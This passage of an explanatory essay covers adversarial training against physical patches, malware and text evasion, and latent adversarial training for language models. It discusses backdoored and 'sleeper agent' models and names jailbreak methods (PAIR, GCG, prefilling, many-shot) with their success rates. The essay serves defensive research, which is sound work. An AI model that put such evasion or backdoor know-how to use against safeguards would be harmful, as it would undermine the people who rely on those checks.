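These models may have failed because robustness to norm-bounded attacks was too hard for them to learn, or they may have learned it and it didn't help against physical objects. Wu and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by testing the same kinds of model on the attacks used in their training.

The defended models did resist norm-bounded attacks. On faces, a curriculum model trained up to a bound of 16 kept 73.6% accuracy against 20-step PGD with a bound of 8, while the undefended network fell to 0%. Smoothing at its highest noise level kept 83.0% accuracy against L2 attacks of length 3, compared with 3.2% without a defence, but it was nearly useless against frames. On signs, the curriculum model that scored 42.5% against stickers scored 86.8% against PGD with a bound of 8, though the PGD test used all kinds of sign.

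This check rules out a complete failure of training, but it does not control for the strength of the attacks. The frame might be a much stronger attack that no training could resist. Ruling that out required training a network that does resist it.

### A rectangle as the stand-in

Wu and colleagues replaced the norm bound with a fixed-size rectangle that the attacker can place anywhere and fill with almost any pattern.

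1. Place a plain grey rectangle at each point of a grid, spaced 5 pixels apart for faces and 2 for signs, and compute the network's loss each time.
2. Keep the position with the highest loss.
3. Run PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle only, with a bound of about half the full pixel range.
4. Train the network to give the original label.

Searching for the position and the pattern together would mean running PGD at every position. Testing positions with a grey rectangle instead still takes up to about 2,000 loss computations per face picture. A faster version computes the gradient of the loss once, sums the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle, and tries the grey rectangle only at the 30 highest-scoring positions (10 for signs). The rectangles covered about 10% of a face picture and 5% of a sign picture.

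| Method | Unaltered signs, all kinds | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.7% | 25% |
| PGD training, curriculum up to 16 | 97.0% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.2% | 62.5% |
| Rectangle training, full search | 92.5% | 90.5% |
| Rectangle training, faster search | 95.8% | 84% |

These results use each method's best settings, and the test had only 40 signs, so a difference of a few points means little. But even the worst of the 16 rectangle settings scored 71%, above the best smoothing result. Against stickers, PGD training gained 17.5 of the 75 points available over ordinary training, and rectangle training gained up to 65.5. Against frames, rectangle training was also far better than the other defences.

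A third attack, the adversarial patch of Brown and colleagues, uses a single pattern designed to make a classifier assign many different pictures to one chosen class. With a patch covering 10% of a face picture, rectangle training kept 97.8% accuracy, compared with 58.8% for the best setting of smoothing, 53.6% for the best PGD-trained network and 41.2% for the undefended network. Some settings of smoothing and PGD training scored lower than the undefended network.

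Every rectangle-trained face recognition network in the comparison scored 0% against PGD with a bound of 8. On signs, rectangle training raised accuracy against PGD from 24.7% to as much as 46.9%. The face result is another counterexample to the idea that a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. An attacker wearing glasses cannot alter the whole picture, and so cannot make the norm-bounded changes that PGD makes.

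### Why such a crude shape worked

The training attacks used 100-by-50-pixel rectangles, so they did not include the eyeglass frames used in the test attacks. Wu and colleagues explain that the defence transfers because each object covers part of the picture and, whatever its shape, has to be small if the attacker wants to avoid suspicion. A network trained on rectangles has to recognise a face or a sign when any one region is misleading, which also helps against other small objects.

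Their other tests mostly support this explanation. Rectangle training also helped against a group of triangles and a circle, a large triangle, and a heart covering 8% of the face. For frames, the rectangle's proportions made little difference as long as its area stayed about the same and PGD ran for enough steps. Area mattered more. One face network trained on 100-by-50 rectangles kept 97.2% accuracy against patches covering 15% of the picture and 81.2% at 20%, but only 24.2% at 25%.

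The result on glasses may also have a simpler explanation. In the examples that Wu and colleagues show, the search often puts the rectangle over the eyes or upper lip, where it does the most damage, so the network had probably been trained on many faces with misleading patterns around the eyes.

This robustness transfers only partly to other physical attacks. *FACESEC* (Tong, Chen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, retrained five face recognition networks on rectangles and attacked them with frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and face masks printed with a coarse grid of colours. Masks succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of the five networks. VGGFace, the type of network used in the original experiment, kept over 70% accuracy against frames and stickers but was very vulnerable to masks.

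A mask hides more of the face than the training rectangle did, which would explain most of these failures. But it does not explain the results for FaceNet, another of the five networks, where rectangle training cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% and helped considerably less against frames and stickers. A developer therefore cannot assume that a stand-in that works for one network will work for another.

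### How realistic the realistic attacks were

Wu and colleagues simulated the glasses and stickers in these experiments by drawing them onto digital pictures, ignoring printing errors and changes of viewpoint. They argue that their results are therefore a lower bound on robustness to the physical versions, since a real attacker faces extra difficulties. The argument holds for a given object, but a real attacker can also choose a different one.

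*Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021) attacked face recognition with ordinary cartoon-style stickers. The attacker chose only where to paste them and at what angle, guided by the scores the system returned, without knowing the model's internals or designing a pattern. In the best physical test, the system failed on 98.46% of video frames while the person's head moved. Since the sticker is a small object in a harmful position, rectangle training is a natural defence to try.

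Conditions on the road favour the defender more. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) rebuilt three published attacks that hide signs from detectors, including the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues. They designed the attacks on public models, printed them and drove four recent commercial car models past them. Of 30 combinations of attack, public model, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs, an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when attacks designed on one model were tested on another. The other two combinations succeeded in every run, both against the same car's stop sign recognition, and one of them used the sticker attack.

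Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason for the failures. In three of the four cars, a sign shown for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car passed its location. An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore work during the whole approach. If it works independently with probability 0.5 on each of five stretches of road, it hides the sign throughout with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An attack that makes the car see a false sign has to work only once, so with the same odds on each stretch it succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

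They applied this reasoning to measurements on public detectors. With full knowledge of the model, the sticker attack hid the sign in 56.8% of video frames on average, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach was 6.6%. This estimate assumes that the attack's success in one stretch of the approach is independent of its success in the others. If successes tend to occur together, the true figure is higher, but it is unlikely to be much above 10%, the attack's success rate between 5 and 10 metres from the sign.

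Memory cannot be the whole explanation, because the only car the attacks fooled remembers signs, and the one car without such memory resisted every attack. A simpler reason is that patterns designed on public models often fail on an unknown commercial one, though some do work. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports altered signs that consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving.

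Given these results, an undefended classifier's score of 25% on single pictures of stickered signs does not imply that three in four cars would miss the sign. Someone who only wants drivers to miss a sign can still knock it over. The findings also suggest that developers should worry more about false signs, which a small rectangle does not represent.

### Patch defences in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work aims to prove that no patch of a given size can change a classifier's answer. PatchCleanser, a 2022 method, hides parts of the picture behind blank squares, arranged so that any patch of the assumed size is completely covered by at least one of them. It classifies the picture under every pair of squares. If all those answers are correct for the clean picture, no single patch can change the final answer, because at least one square will always hide it. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues,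 2025) needs only one round of masking and certifies 75.5% of ImageNet pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser.

Road signs are harder, because a square large enough to cover a patch can also cover the digits of a speed limit. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser with an ordinarily trained network certified only 4.8% of German road signs. Training the network on signs with the same blank squares placed over them raised this to 60.0%. The squares contain no adversarial pattern, so they imitate the attack even more crudely than Wu and colleagues' rectangles, but the guarantee covers any pattern the attacker chooses.

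Most such guarantees apply to clean pictures that someone later attacks, but a deployed system may receive a picture that already contains a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) extends masking to this case and reaches 35.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet for a patch 16 pixels wide. All three methods assume one patch of limited size, so their guarantees don't cover several stickers or a patterned shirt.

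Defences without guarantees cover more situations but are easier to break. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences for programs that locate people in pictures, using 94 types of patch. The best defence raised average precision, a detection score out of 100, from 30.7 to 76.5. Attacks designed against specific defences substantially bypassed many of them. Most defences improved detection little against natural-looking patches, though those patches did less damage to begin with. Results on digital pictures did not always hold for printed patches filmed by a camera. One of the best defences on digital pictures fell behind many others in the printed tests because it mistook people for patches and removed them.

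Training on a wider variety of patches helped, but unevenly. On one type of patch left out of training, it raised the score of SAC, a defence that finds and blanks out patches, from 4.2 to 71.3, but raised another defence's score only from 18.3 to 22.4. Attackers have also moved away from the conspicuous square patch. *IAP* (2025) describes a barely visible patch that got past all six defences tested, and got past SAC every time. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) tested physical textures, which are patterns that can spread over a large surface such as clothing. SAC raised the detection score from 0.2 to 60.8 against one texture but left it at 5.9 against another.

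## Text, botnet and malware classifiers: when unrealistic attacks help and when they do not

An attacker could print most of the patterns that a training search finds for a pair of glasses or a sticker. But when a search freely changes the numerical description of a program, network traffic or a sentence, it usually arrives at numbers that no working program, real traffic or ordinary sentence could produce. These searches take little compute, however, and training on their unrealistic examples might still teach a model to resist attacks that could really occur.

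### Changing a program and changing its numbers

A malware detector classifies a program using a list of numbers that describe it, called features, such as a 1 if the program requests a certain permission and a 0 if it does not. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains these lists, from the problem space, which contains the programs. PGD works in the feature space and adjusts the numbers directly, but a malware author has to change the program and accept whatever numbers result.

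There is no simple way to convert features back into a program, because different programs can have the same features and many lists of features match no program. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from network traffic, where the total number of bytes must equal the number of connections times the average bytes per connection. Suppose a computer makes 20 connections averaging 500 bytes, for a total of 10,000 bytes. PGD might raise the total to 10,600, lower the average to 480 and leave the count at 20. No traffic could have these features, because 20 times 480 is 9,600.

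Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements for a realistic attack. The attacker must have a way to make the change, the program must still do its job, the result must look plausible to a person who inspects it, and the change must survive routine cleaning, such as the removal of unused code. Meeting these requirements usually alters features that the attacker did not mean to touch. Code that calls a new function, for example, also needs code to prepare the function's inputs. If x is the original feature list, δ the intended change and η the side effects, the detector receives

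x + δ + η

The attacker generally cannot compute η in advance, and it may make the program look more or less suspicious.

They also prove that an attack on a program can succeed only if some change to its features that obeys the known rules for features also succeeds. In principle this favours the defender, because a detector that withstood every such change would also withstand every real attack. But feature-space training normally limits the size of the change as well, while a malware author can add as much harmless code as they like.

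They tested their attack on two Android malware detectors. One was Sec-SVM, a linear classifier that spreads its weight evenly over many features, the principle that worked best for Demontis and colleagues against attackers who change only a few features. The attack copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones and evaded both detectors every time, excluding apps on which the copying tool crashed. Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, but producing an app still took only minutes on average.

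### One model, three kinds of training

Dyrmishi and colleagues measured how well training on unrealistic attacks protects a model against a realistic one. In three applications, they tested three versions of each model against the realistic attack: one with no adversarial training, one trained on unrealistic attacks and one trained on the realistic attack itself.

- **Text.** The model was DistilBERT, a small language model, which they trained to classify film reviews, tweets or news stories. The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, swaps characters, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic one, TextFooler, swaps words for near-synonyms, as in "faintly executed comedy". A spelling and grammar checker removed 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples but only 7.31% of TextFooler's.
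- **Botnet traffic.** A botnet is a group of hijacked computers under an attacker's control, and the model was a neural network that looks for its traffic. The unrealistic attack was PGD. The realistic one, FENCE, also follows gradients but adjusts related features together, so that the arithmetic still works. None of the PGD examples obeyed the known constraints, and all of the FENCE examples did.
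- **Windows malware.** The model was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The unrealistic attacks were PGD and two versions of a genetic algorithm, MoEvA2, one of which respected some of the constraints on features. The realistic attack, AIMED, modifies the program file itself and runs the result in an isolated environment to check that it still works.

The results are easier to compare as the share of the possible gain that unrealistic training achieved:

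gap closed = (accuracy after unrealistic training − accuracy without it) ÷ (accuracy after realistic training − accuracy without it)

All three terms are robust accuracy against the realistic attack. For malware, the calculation is (76.83 − 76.25) ÷ (95.24 − 76.25) = 0.58 ÷ 18.99, or about 3%.

| Data | No adversarial training | Unrealistic training | Realistic training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
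| Windows malware (PGD) | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% | 3% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% | 24% |
| News topics (AG News) | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% | 12% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The test used roughly 1,070 malware files, so the gain from PGD amounts to about six files. Training on either version of MoEvA2 slightly lowered accuracy. One version followed some of the rules of the problem space, but that was evidently not enough to help.

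The text figures probably understate how much DeepWordBug training helps, because the third model was trained on the same attack used to test it. Dyrmishi and colleagues also tested the text models on PWWS, another synonym attack, which none of them had been trained on. Against PWWS, DeepWordBug training closed 48% of the gap on film reviews, 36% on tweets and 56% on news. The measure also doesn't show how well the realistic training worked. On film reviews, even the model trained on TextFooler misclassified more than four in five TextFooler attacks.

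The botnet result is impressive mainly for Neris. On the other two botnets in the study, models without adversarial training already resisted 85% and 71% of the FENCE attacks, so there was less to gain. Because both kinds of adversarial training reached 100% every time, the test could not show which was better. A stronger realistic attack might have shown a difference.

### Direction, distance and choice of features

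Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by comparing where the two kinds of attack move an example. Cosine similarity measures whether they move it in the same direction: 1 means exactly the same, and 0 means at right angles. A measure they call aggressiveness shows how far an attack goes:

aggressiveness = distance from the original to the attacked example ÷ distance from the original to the nearest genuine example of the class the attacker wants

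For malware, a value of 1 means the attack moved the file as far as the nearest harmless file that the model classifies correctly.

| Data | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |

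The malware attacks also differed in which features they changed. PGD slightly changed nearly all of the 24,222 features, while MoEvA2 changed only some of the features that describe how often each byte value occurs. AIMED changed byte-frequency features and many features that record which system functions a program imports. On Neris, by contrast, PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which botnets often use.

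This explanation fits the malware result well, but it does much less to explain why botnet training worked so much better than text training. The cosine similarities are about the same for both, and the distances match far better for text than for Neris, where FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD, although Dyrmishi and colleagues call the two similarly aggressive. The text similarities are hard to compare with the others because the team measured them in the model's last layer instead of in the input features. Any attack that changes the model's answer probably has to move an example in much the same direction in that layer. The team also found that TextFooler's examples spread over a wider region than DeepWordBug's, which seems more useful for explaining the text result.

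A simpler explanation, using the sets P and A from the first section, may be that robustness carries over when P contains A and training searches P well enough. In the botnet experiment, P contained A. PGD and FENCE had the same L2 limit of 12, so PGD could make any change that FENCE could, along with many impossible ones. The malware attack moved files far outside the region where PGD put its examples. For text, typos and synonyms overlap little as changes to a sentence, though they have partly similar effects inside the model. This explanation fits all three applications, but many others would also fit so few cases.

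The applications also differ in ways unrelated to realism. The botnet model faced new attacks throughout its training, whereas the malware model was retrained on a single batch of 1,500 attacked files. PGD needs gradients, which a random forest does not have, so the team ran it on a substitute neural network and gave the results to the forest. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (Salman, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that programs altered to fool one detector are generally less effective against others, so the PGD examples may have been weak attacks on the forest. This cannot be the whole explanation, because MoEvA2 needs no gradients and did no better. The study also tested only one realistic attack for malware and one for botnets. Its explanation rests on correlations, and it did not vary the direction or aggressiveness of an attack while holding everything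 else fixed.

The malware distances also warrant some caution. The paper reports a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 629 for one version of MoEvA2, which is impossible for a few thousand values that cannot be negative. AIMED clearly moved files much further than the other attacks, but its exact distance may be wrong.

### More of the same examples

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether using more unrealistic examples could make up for their lack of realism. They raised the number of attacked malware files from 1,500 to 6,000 and the length of text training from 5 passes through the data to 20, but neither change brought a lasting gain. They conclude that if unrealistic examples do not help at a small scale, they never will.

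This was a fair comparison of running time for text, where TextFooler takes 4.7 times as long per example as DeepWordBug, but not for malware. At the reported speeds, AIMED needs about 19 hours to produce 1,500 files, while PGD needs 12 seconds to produce 6,000. With equal running time, PGD would have produced tens of millions of examples. The flat results make a large gain unlikely, but a fourfold increase is too small to justify "never".

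### Keeping the features an attack needs

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, had run a similar comparison on malicious PDF files, with more encouraging results for the feature space. Their main realistic attack, EvadeML, inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF and checks in an isolated environment that the file still does harm. Their feature-space attack looks for the feature list x that minimises

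f(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²

where f is the detector's score for maliciousness, x₀ is the original list and λ sets the price of each change. Most of the detectors used yes-or-no features, for which the second term simply counts the features changed. After each round of attacks, the team added the successful ones to the training data and retrained the detector.

Training in the feature space helped, but it left a clear gap on two detectors that examine a PDF's internal structure. The team then identified what they call conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the attack. One example is the structure that holds a script and runs it when the file opens. They found eight among about 6,000 features for the detector SL2013 and seven among about 1,000 for its successor, Hidost. They then repeated the training without letting the attack change these features.

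| Detector | No retraining | Feature-space attack | Feature-space attack, conserved features fixed | EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |

In robust accuracy against EvadeML on 100 test files, the extra rule raised the share of the gap closed from about 58% to 89% for SL2013, and from 71% to slightly over 100% for Hidost. A plausible reason is that the unrestricted attack often removed the parts that make a file dangerous. Training on these files then taught the detector to label them malicious, and so to stop relying on its best evidence. This would be the same fault that Tramèr and colleagues found in digit classifiers whose output stayed the same after the digit had changed.

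The choice of which features to fix matters. When only the features related to JavaScript were fixed, as an expert might do, SL2013 reached 100% robust accuracy but Hidost only 53%. For a third detector, PDFRate, which uses a file's content and metadata, training on the plain feature-space attack was enough without fixing any features. It raised robust accuracy from 2% to 100%, compared with 96% for training on EvadeML.

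Tong and colleagues also tested the retrained detectors on attacks that none of them had trained on, and the ranking reversed. MalGAN, which adds features typical of harmless files, evaded most of the detectors trained on EvadeML every time, but never evaded those trained in the feature space with conserved features fixed. The team did not build PDFs for MalGAN, but judged that an attacker easily could. Another attack, which disguised the names of certain PDF elements, cut the robustness of the EvadeML-trained version of PDFRate to about 30%, while the version with plain feature-space training stayed at 100%.

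A realistic attack can also be a poor stand-in for the real adversary if it is too narrow. EvadeML produced only working malware, but it found only some of the ways to evade a detector, and training on it protected mainly against those. The feature-space attack tried many impossible changes but also covered more of the possible ones. However, training on it made several of the detectors noticeably worse at catching ordinary malware when few false alarms were allowed.

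### Malware detectors since 2024

In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) cite the results of Dyrmishi and colleagues to argue that developers should train on all the changes an attacker can make and only those. They hardened a commercial antivirus product's model, which classifies reports of what a program did when it ran. They first worked out that a malware author could add entries of any kind to a report and replace most kinds, but could not remove any. A learning algorithm then searched for combinations of these changes that evaded the model.

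Their method also avoids much of the time that realistic attacks would take. Running every altered program would have taken about seven years per training session, so they edited the reports directly, within the same rules, which took about 45 hours. They point out that a defender needs only the features a working program would have, while an attacker has to build the program. Attack success fell from about 100% to about 0% after several rounds, but that result covers only the changes on their list and malware from three families.

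Later work strongly supports the "all" in their advice. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained seven Android malware detectors on two realistic attacks that insert code from the same collection of harmless fragments. The first attack always picks the fragment that looks best at the moment, while the second, also called REPLICANT, learns a strategy by trial and error. REPLICANT still evaded detectors trained on the first attack 62.4% of the time on average. Against detectors trained on REPLICANT, it succeeded 9.9% of the time and the first attack succeeded 16.3% of the time. Both attacks could make the same changes, so the difference came from how widely each one searched.

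McFadden and colleagues then trained the detectors on only half of the fragments. REPLICANT succeeded 8.7% of the time when it had the same half, but 91.3% of the time when it had the full collection. The extra fragments were of the same general kind as those used in training, but they still undid almost all the protection. The evidence for "only" is weaker, because impossible changes worked well for Tong and colleagues.

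Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found that training a detector on either PGD or MalGuise gave no useful protection against the other. Their detector turns a Windows program into an image and classifies the image. PGD changes every pixel a little, while MalGuise, the realistic attack, rewrites parts of the program and so alters only scattered parts of the image. Training on PGD did not consistently reduce MalGuise's success rate, which started at only 13%, and sometimes increased it. Training on MalGuise cut that rate to between 3% and 5% but left PGD's at 100%. The remaining weakness to PGD matters less in practice, because a malware author cannot edit the image pixel by pixel.

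Developers can also avoid having to choose a training attack by building a detector that a whole class of changes cannot fool. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) studies monotonic detectors, whose maliciousness score can never fall when a program gains a feature, so padding a program with harmless material does not help the attacker. The paper also argues that the problem should be solved partly through the choice of features. Tong and colleagues had earlier reduced PDFRate's 135 features to yes-or-no values, which raised its robust accuracy against EvadeML from 2% to 100% without adversarial training.

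## Latent adversarial training: attacking the model's internal state instead of its input

A malware detector receives a list of features, and training can attack that list without building a program. At each layer, a neural network also computes its own numerical description of the input, called a latent, and training can attack latents too. Someone typing a message to a language model cannot edit its latents, so these attacks are even less realistic than PGD's impossible programs. They appeal to researchers because a search can find bad latents more easily than bad inputs.

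### Searching a larger and easier space

The idea came from a concern about failures that no search over inputs could find. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) gives an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A model behaves well unless its input contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but adversarial training would never produce this input because it would first have to factor the number. Someone might still publish the factors once the model was in use. The same problem arises with any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce.

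Christiano's answer was to make the search easier by letting the adversary describe an input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", instead of supplying a complete one. Christiano calls this description a pseudo-input and sets two conditions. If the model misbehaves on any pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find such a pseudo-input easily, and it must still be feasible for the model to behave well on all of them. Allowing more kinds of description makes the first condition easier to meet but the second harder. No model could pass if the adversary were allowed to describe "whatever inputs would make this model want to kill everyone".

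Hubinger suggests weighting descriptions instead of strictly limiting them. The penalty for each description would be the probability that it comes true in deployment, multiplied by the probability that the model then misbehaves. This would allow far-fetched descriptions but give them little weight. But it requires a good estimate of what will happen in deployment, and developers use proxies largely because they lack one.

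In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) proposed a more concrete version, in which an adversary called the Surgeon edits the model's activations directly, for example by adding 5 to the output of one neuron. In the RSA-2048 example, the Surgeon only has to find the activations that the factors would change, not the factors themselves.

A Surgeon with no limits would always win. For example, it could edit the last layer to force out a word that the model is being trained never to produce. Jermyn therefore proposed keeping the Surgeon away from the last few layers, letting it change only a fraction of a layer's activations (perhaps 10%), and limiting the size of each change. Jermyn also accepted a reader's objection that training might make the model's switches harder for the Surgeon to find instead of removing them. The model would then look robust only because the search was too weak,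 as with gradient masking in image classifiers.

### The objective

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested the method on image and language models. It divides a model into two parts: f turns an input x into a latent f(x), and g turns the latent into an output. Input-space adversarial training adds the change δ to the input x. Latent adversarial training adds it to f(x) instead, within a norm bound of the same kind:

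minimise over θ: E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

PGD can search for δ in the latent space of any neural network, but not directly in text, because one word can't be changed into another in small steps. Researchers often attack the embeddings instead, which are the lists of numbers that represent words as they enter the network. Casper and colleagues used this as their input-space method for text. Their text experiments therefore compare attacks on the embeddings with attacks a few layers later, and neither kind of training used altered text.

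Casper and colleagues aim for robustness to failures that developers have not foreseen, such as new attacks or backdoors. A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour planted in training that appears only when the input contains a trigger. They state that the threat they consider is not an attacker with access to the latents, so their perturbation set is openly a proxy, unlike the norm bounds in many of the defence papers that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. They chose it because networks represent concepts more compactly and abstractly in their later layers, so one small region of latent space might stand for many inputs that look nothing alike.

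An attack on latents can reach some that no input produces. Suppose a layer turns a number x into the pair (max(0, x), max(0, −x)). One of the two values is always zero, so no input produces the latent (1, 1), but an attack can reach it by adding 1 to the second value of (1, 0). Text models also have such latents because a prompt of fixed length has only finitely many possible wordings, while its latents lie in a continuous space. Training on latents that no input produces may waste effort, but it also lets the attack activate a harmful mechanism without finding the input that would normally activate it.

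### When the proxy would be enough

Everything a model does after the attacked layer depends only on the latent there. This gives a sufficient condition for robustness, which can be called the coverage condition:

for every real attack x′, some training example x with the same correct response satisfies ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε

If this holds, and the trained model responds correctly to every latent within ε of a training example, then no real attack can succeed. Both distances must use the final model's f, because training changes f as well as g. The condition is not necessary, since a model may also respond correctly to latents outside the covered regions.

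For example, suppose the attacked layer computes just two numbers. Training used one harmful request, with latent (3, 0), and a radius of 2. The model now refuses at every latent within a distance of 2 from (3, 0).

| Input | Latent | Distance from (3, 0) | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request in slang | (2, 1) | 1.4 | Yes |
| Harmful request in a rare language | (0.5, 2) | 3.2 | No |
| Harmless question | (1, −2) | 2.8 | No |

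Training guarantees that the slang version fails, but not that the rare-language version does. Raising the radius to 3.3 would cover the rare-language version, but it would also cover the harmless question, so the model would be trained to both refuse and answer at the same latent. A better solution is to add a second harmful request, in another rare language, to the training data. Its latent, (0, 3), is only 1.1 away from the uncovered attack, so the original radius of 2 is enough. Coverage depends on the training examples as much as on the radius.

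A developer can measure these distances only for known attacks. In language models, even some known attacks have no defined distance from a training prompt, because many jailbreaks add a lot of text and a longer prompt has a larger latent.

A reader of Jermyn's post described another way that coverage could fail. Suppose the switch for bad behaviour is a neuron whose output is very large when the factors of RSA-2048 appear and very small otherwise. A Surgeon limited to small changes to each neuron cannot flip the switch directly. It would have to find many small changes to earlier neurons that together flip it, which might be as hard as factoring the number. The reader suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones. This is the same contrast as between the L-infinity and one-feature attackers in the first section,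 but inside the network.

### Results on pictures and text

Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in each model by training it on poisoned data, then trained it further on clean data with input-space attacks, latent attacks or random changes to the latents. They ran each method with several perturbation radii and saved the model at several points in every run. For each method, they plotted the saved models' performance on clean data against robustness to get a trade-off curve, and used the area under the curve to summarise how good the available trade-offs were.

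The image model was a ResNet-50 with eight backdoors. Four used a small patch as the trigger, and the other four used a natural feature that already appeared in some photographs. The team also tested the model on 18 attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark of unforeseen attacks, leaving out the two norm-bounded ones.

| Test | Extra improvement in area from latent training, relative to input-space training |
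|---|---|
| ImageNet, 18 held-out attacks | 68% |
| ImageNet, patch backdoors | 68% |
| ImageNet, natural-feature backdoors | 1.5% |
| Text classification, attacks written by people | 1.1% |
| Text classification, backdoors | 1.0% |

These figures compare areas, so they do not mean that the model classified 68% more attacked pictures correctly. Still, latent training produced every model on the ImageNet trade-off curves. Random changes to the latents of the same size did worse, so the benefit came from searching for harmful changes. Most of the models trained with input-space attacks became less robust to the 18 held-out attacks. The result is much weaker for natural features, which are probably the triggers that a developer would find hardest to notice.

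The successful ImageNet attacks also broke one of Jermyn's proposed rules. They changed the latents after the network's last convolutional block, where only an averaging step and a final linear layer remain before the output. The rule may matter more for models that generate text, where an edit near the output can force the model to produce a particular word.

The text classifier detected descriptions of people being injured. Its backdoors were eight specific mislabeled sentences, each repeated 250 times in the poisoned data. Latent training did best for models that balanced clean performance and robustness, but not at every trade-off between the two, and its gains were small, at about 1%.

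The text-generation results were inconsistent. The team planted eight backdoors, each linking a keyword to a nonsensical sentence, in Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They then trained the model further on harmless examples from either Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data or BeaverTails. Latent training removed the backdoors better than embedding attacks did on the Anthropic data but worse on BeaverTails, even though the backdoors were identical. On BeaverTails, latent training was still better at making the model forget undesirable text in general. On the Anthropic data, the methods were indistinguishable by that measure, probably because the preferred and rejected examples were too similar.

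Some runs also strengthened a backdoor, making the model more likely to produce the planted sentence after its keyword. This happened with embedding attacks, latent attacks and random changes, so searching for the worst change cannot be the only cause. A later section covers a better-known case, in which adversarial training strengthened a backdoor in a "sleeper agent" model.

The choice of layer also matters. In the text classifier, most early layers gave fairly good results, and the third of 24 gave the best. The team chose layers by comparing clean and robust performance. For the text classifier, this comparison repeated the experiment with attacks written by people, so the choice used some information about attacks that the method is supposed to handle without having seen them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that latent training is less predictable than input-space training and takes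 more effort to set up. They also found no principled way to choose the radius, which the coverage condition depends on.

### Steering the attack towards a chosen behaviour

These attacks were untargeted, so a language model that should refuse a request could fail by producing gibberish, which is not what a real attacker wants. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a target. For each prompt x they supplied a good response y and a bad response ỹ. Training then alternates between two steps:

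1. Find the δ within the bound that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ), so that the model is as likely as possible to give the bad response.
2. Keep δ fixed and update the model to give the good response y.

They attacked four evenly spaced layers, each with its own L2 bound, and changed only the prompt's latents. Training on ordinary conversations, or penalizing departures from the original model's answers to them, helped preserve the model's other abilities.

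The jailbreak experiments combined latent attacks with embedding attacks and refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B-instruct. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, while AutoPrompt and GCG use gradients to search for text that stops the model from refusing. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's answer. The many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of the model complying.

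| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

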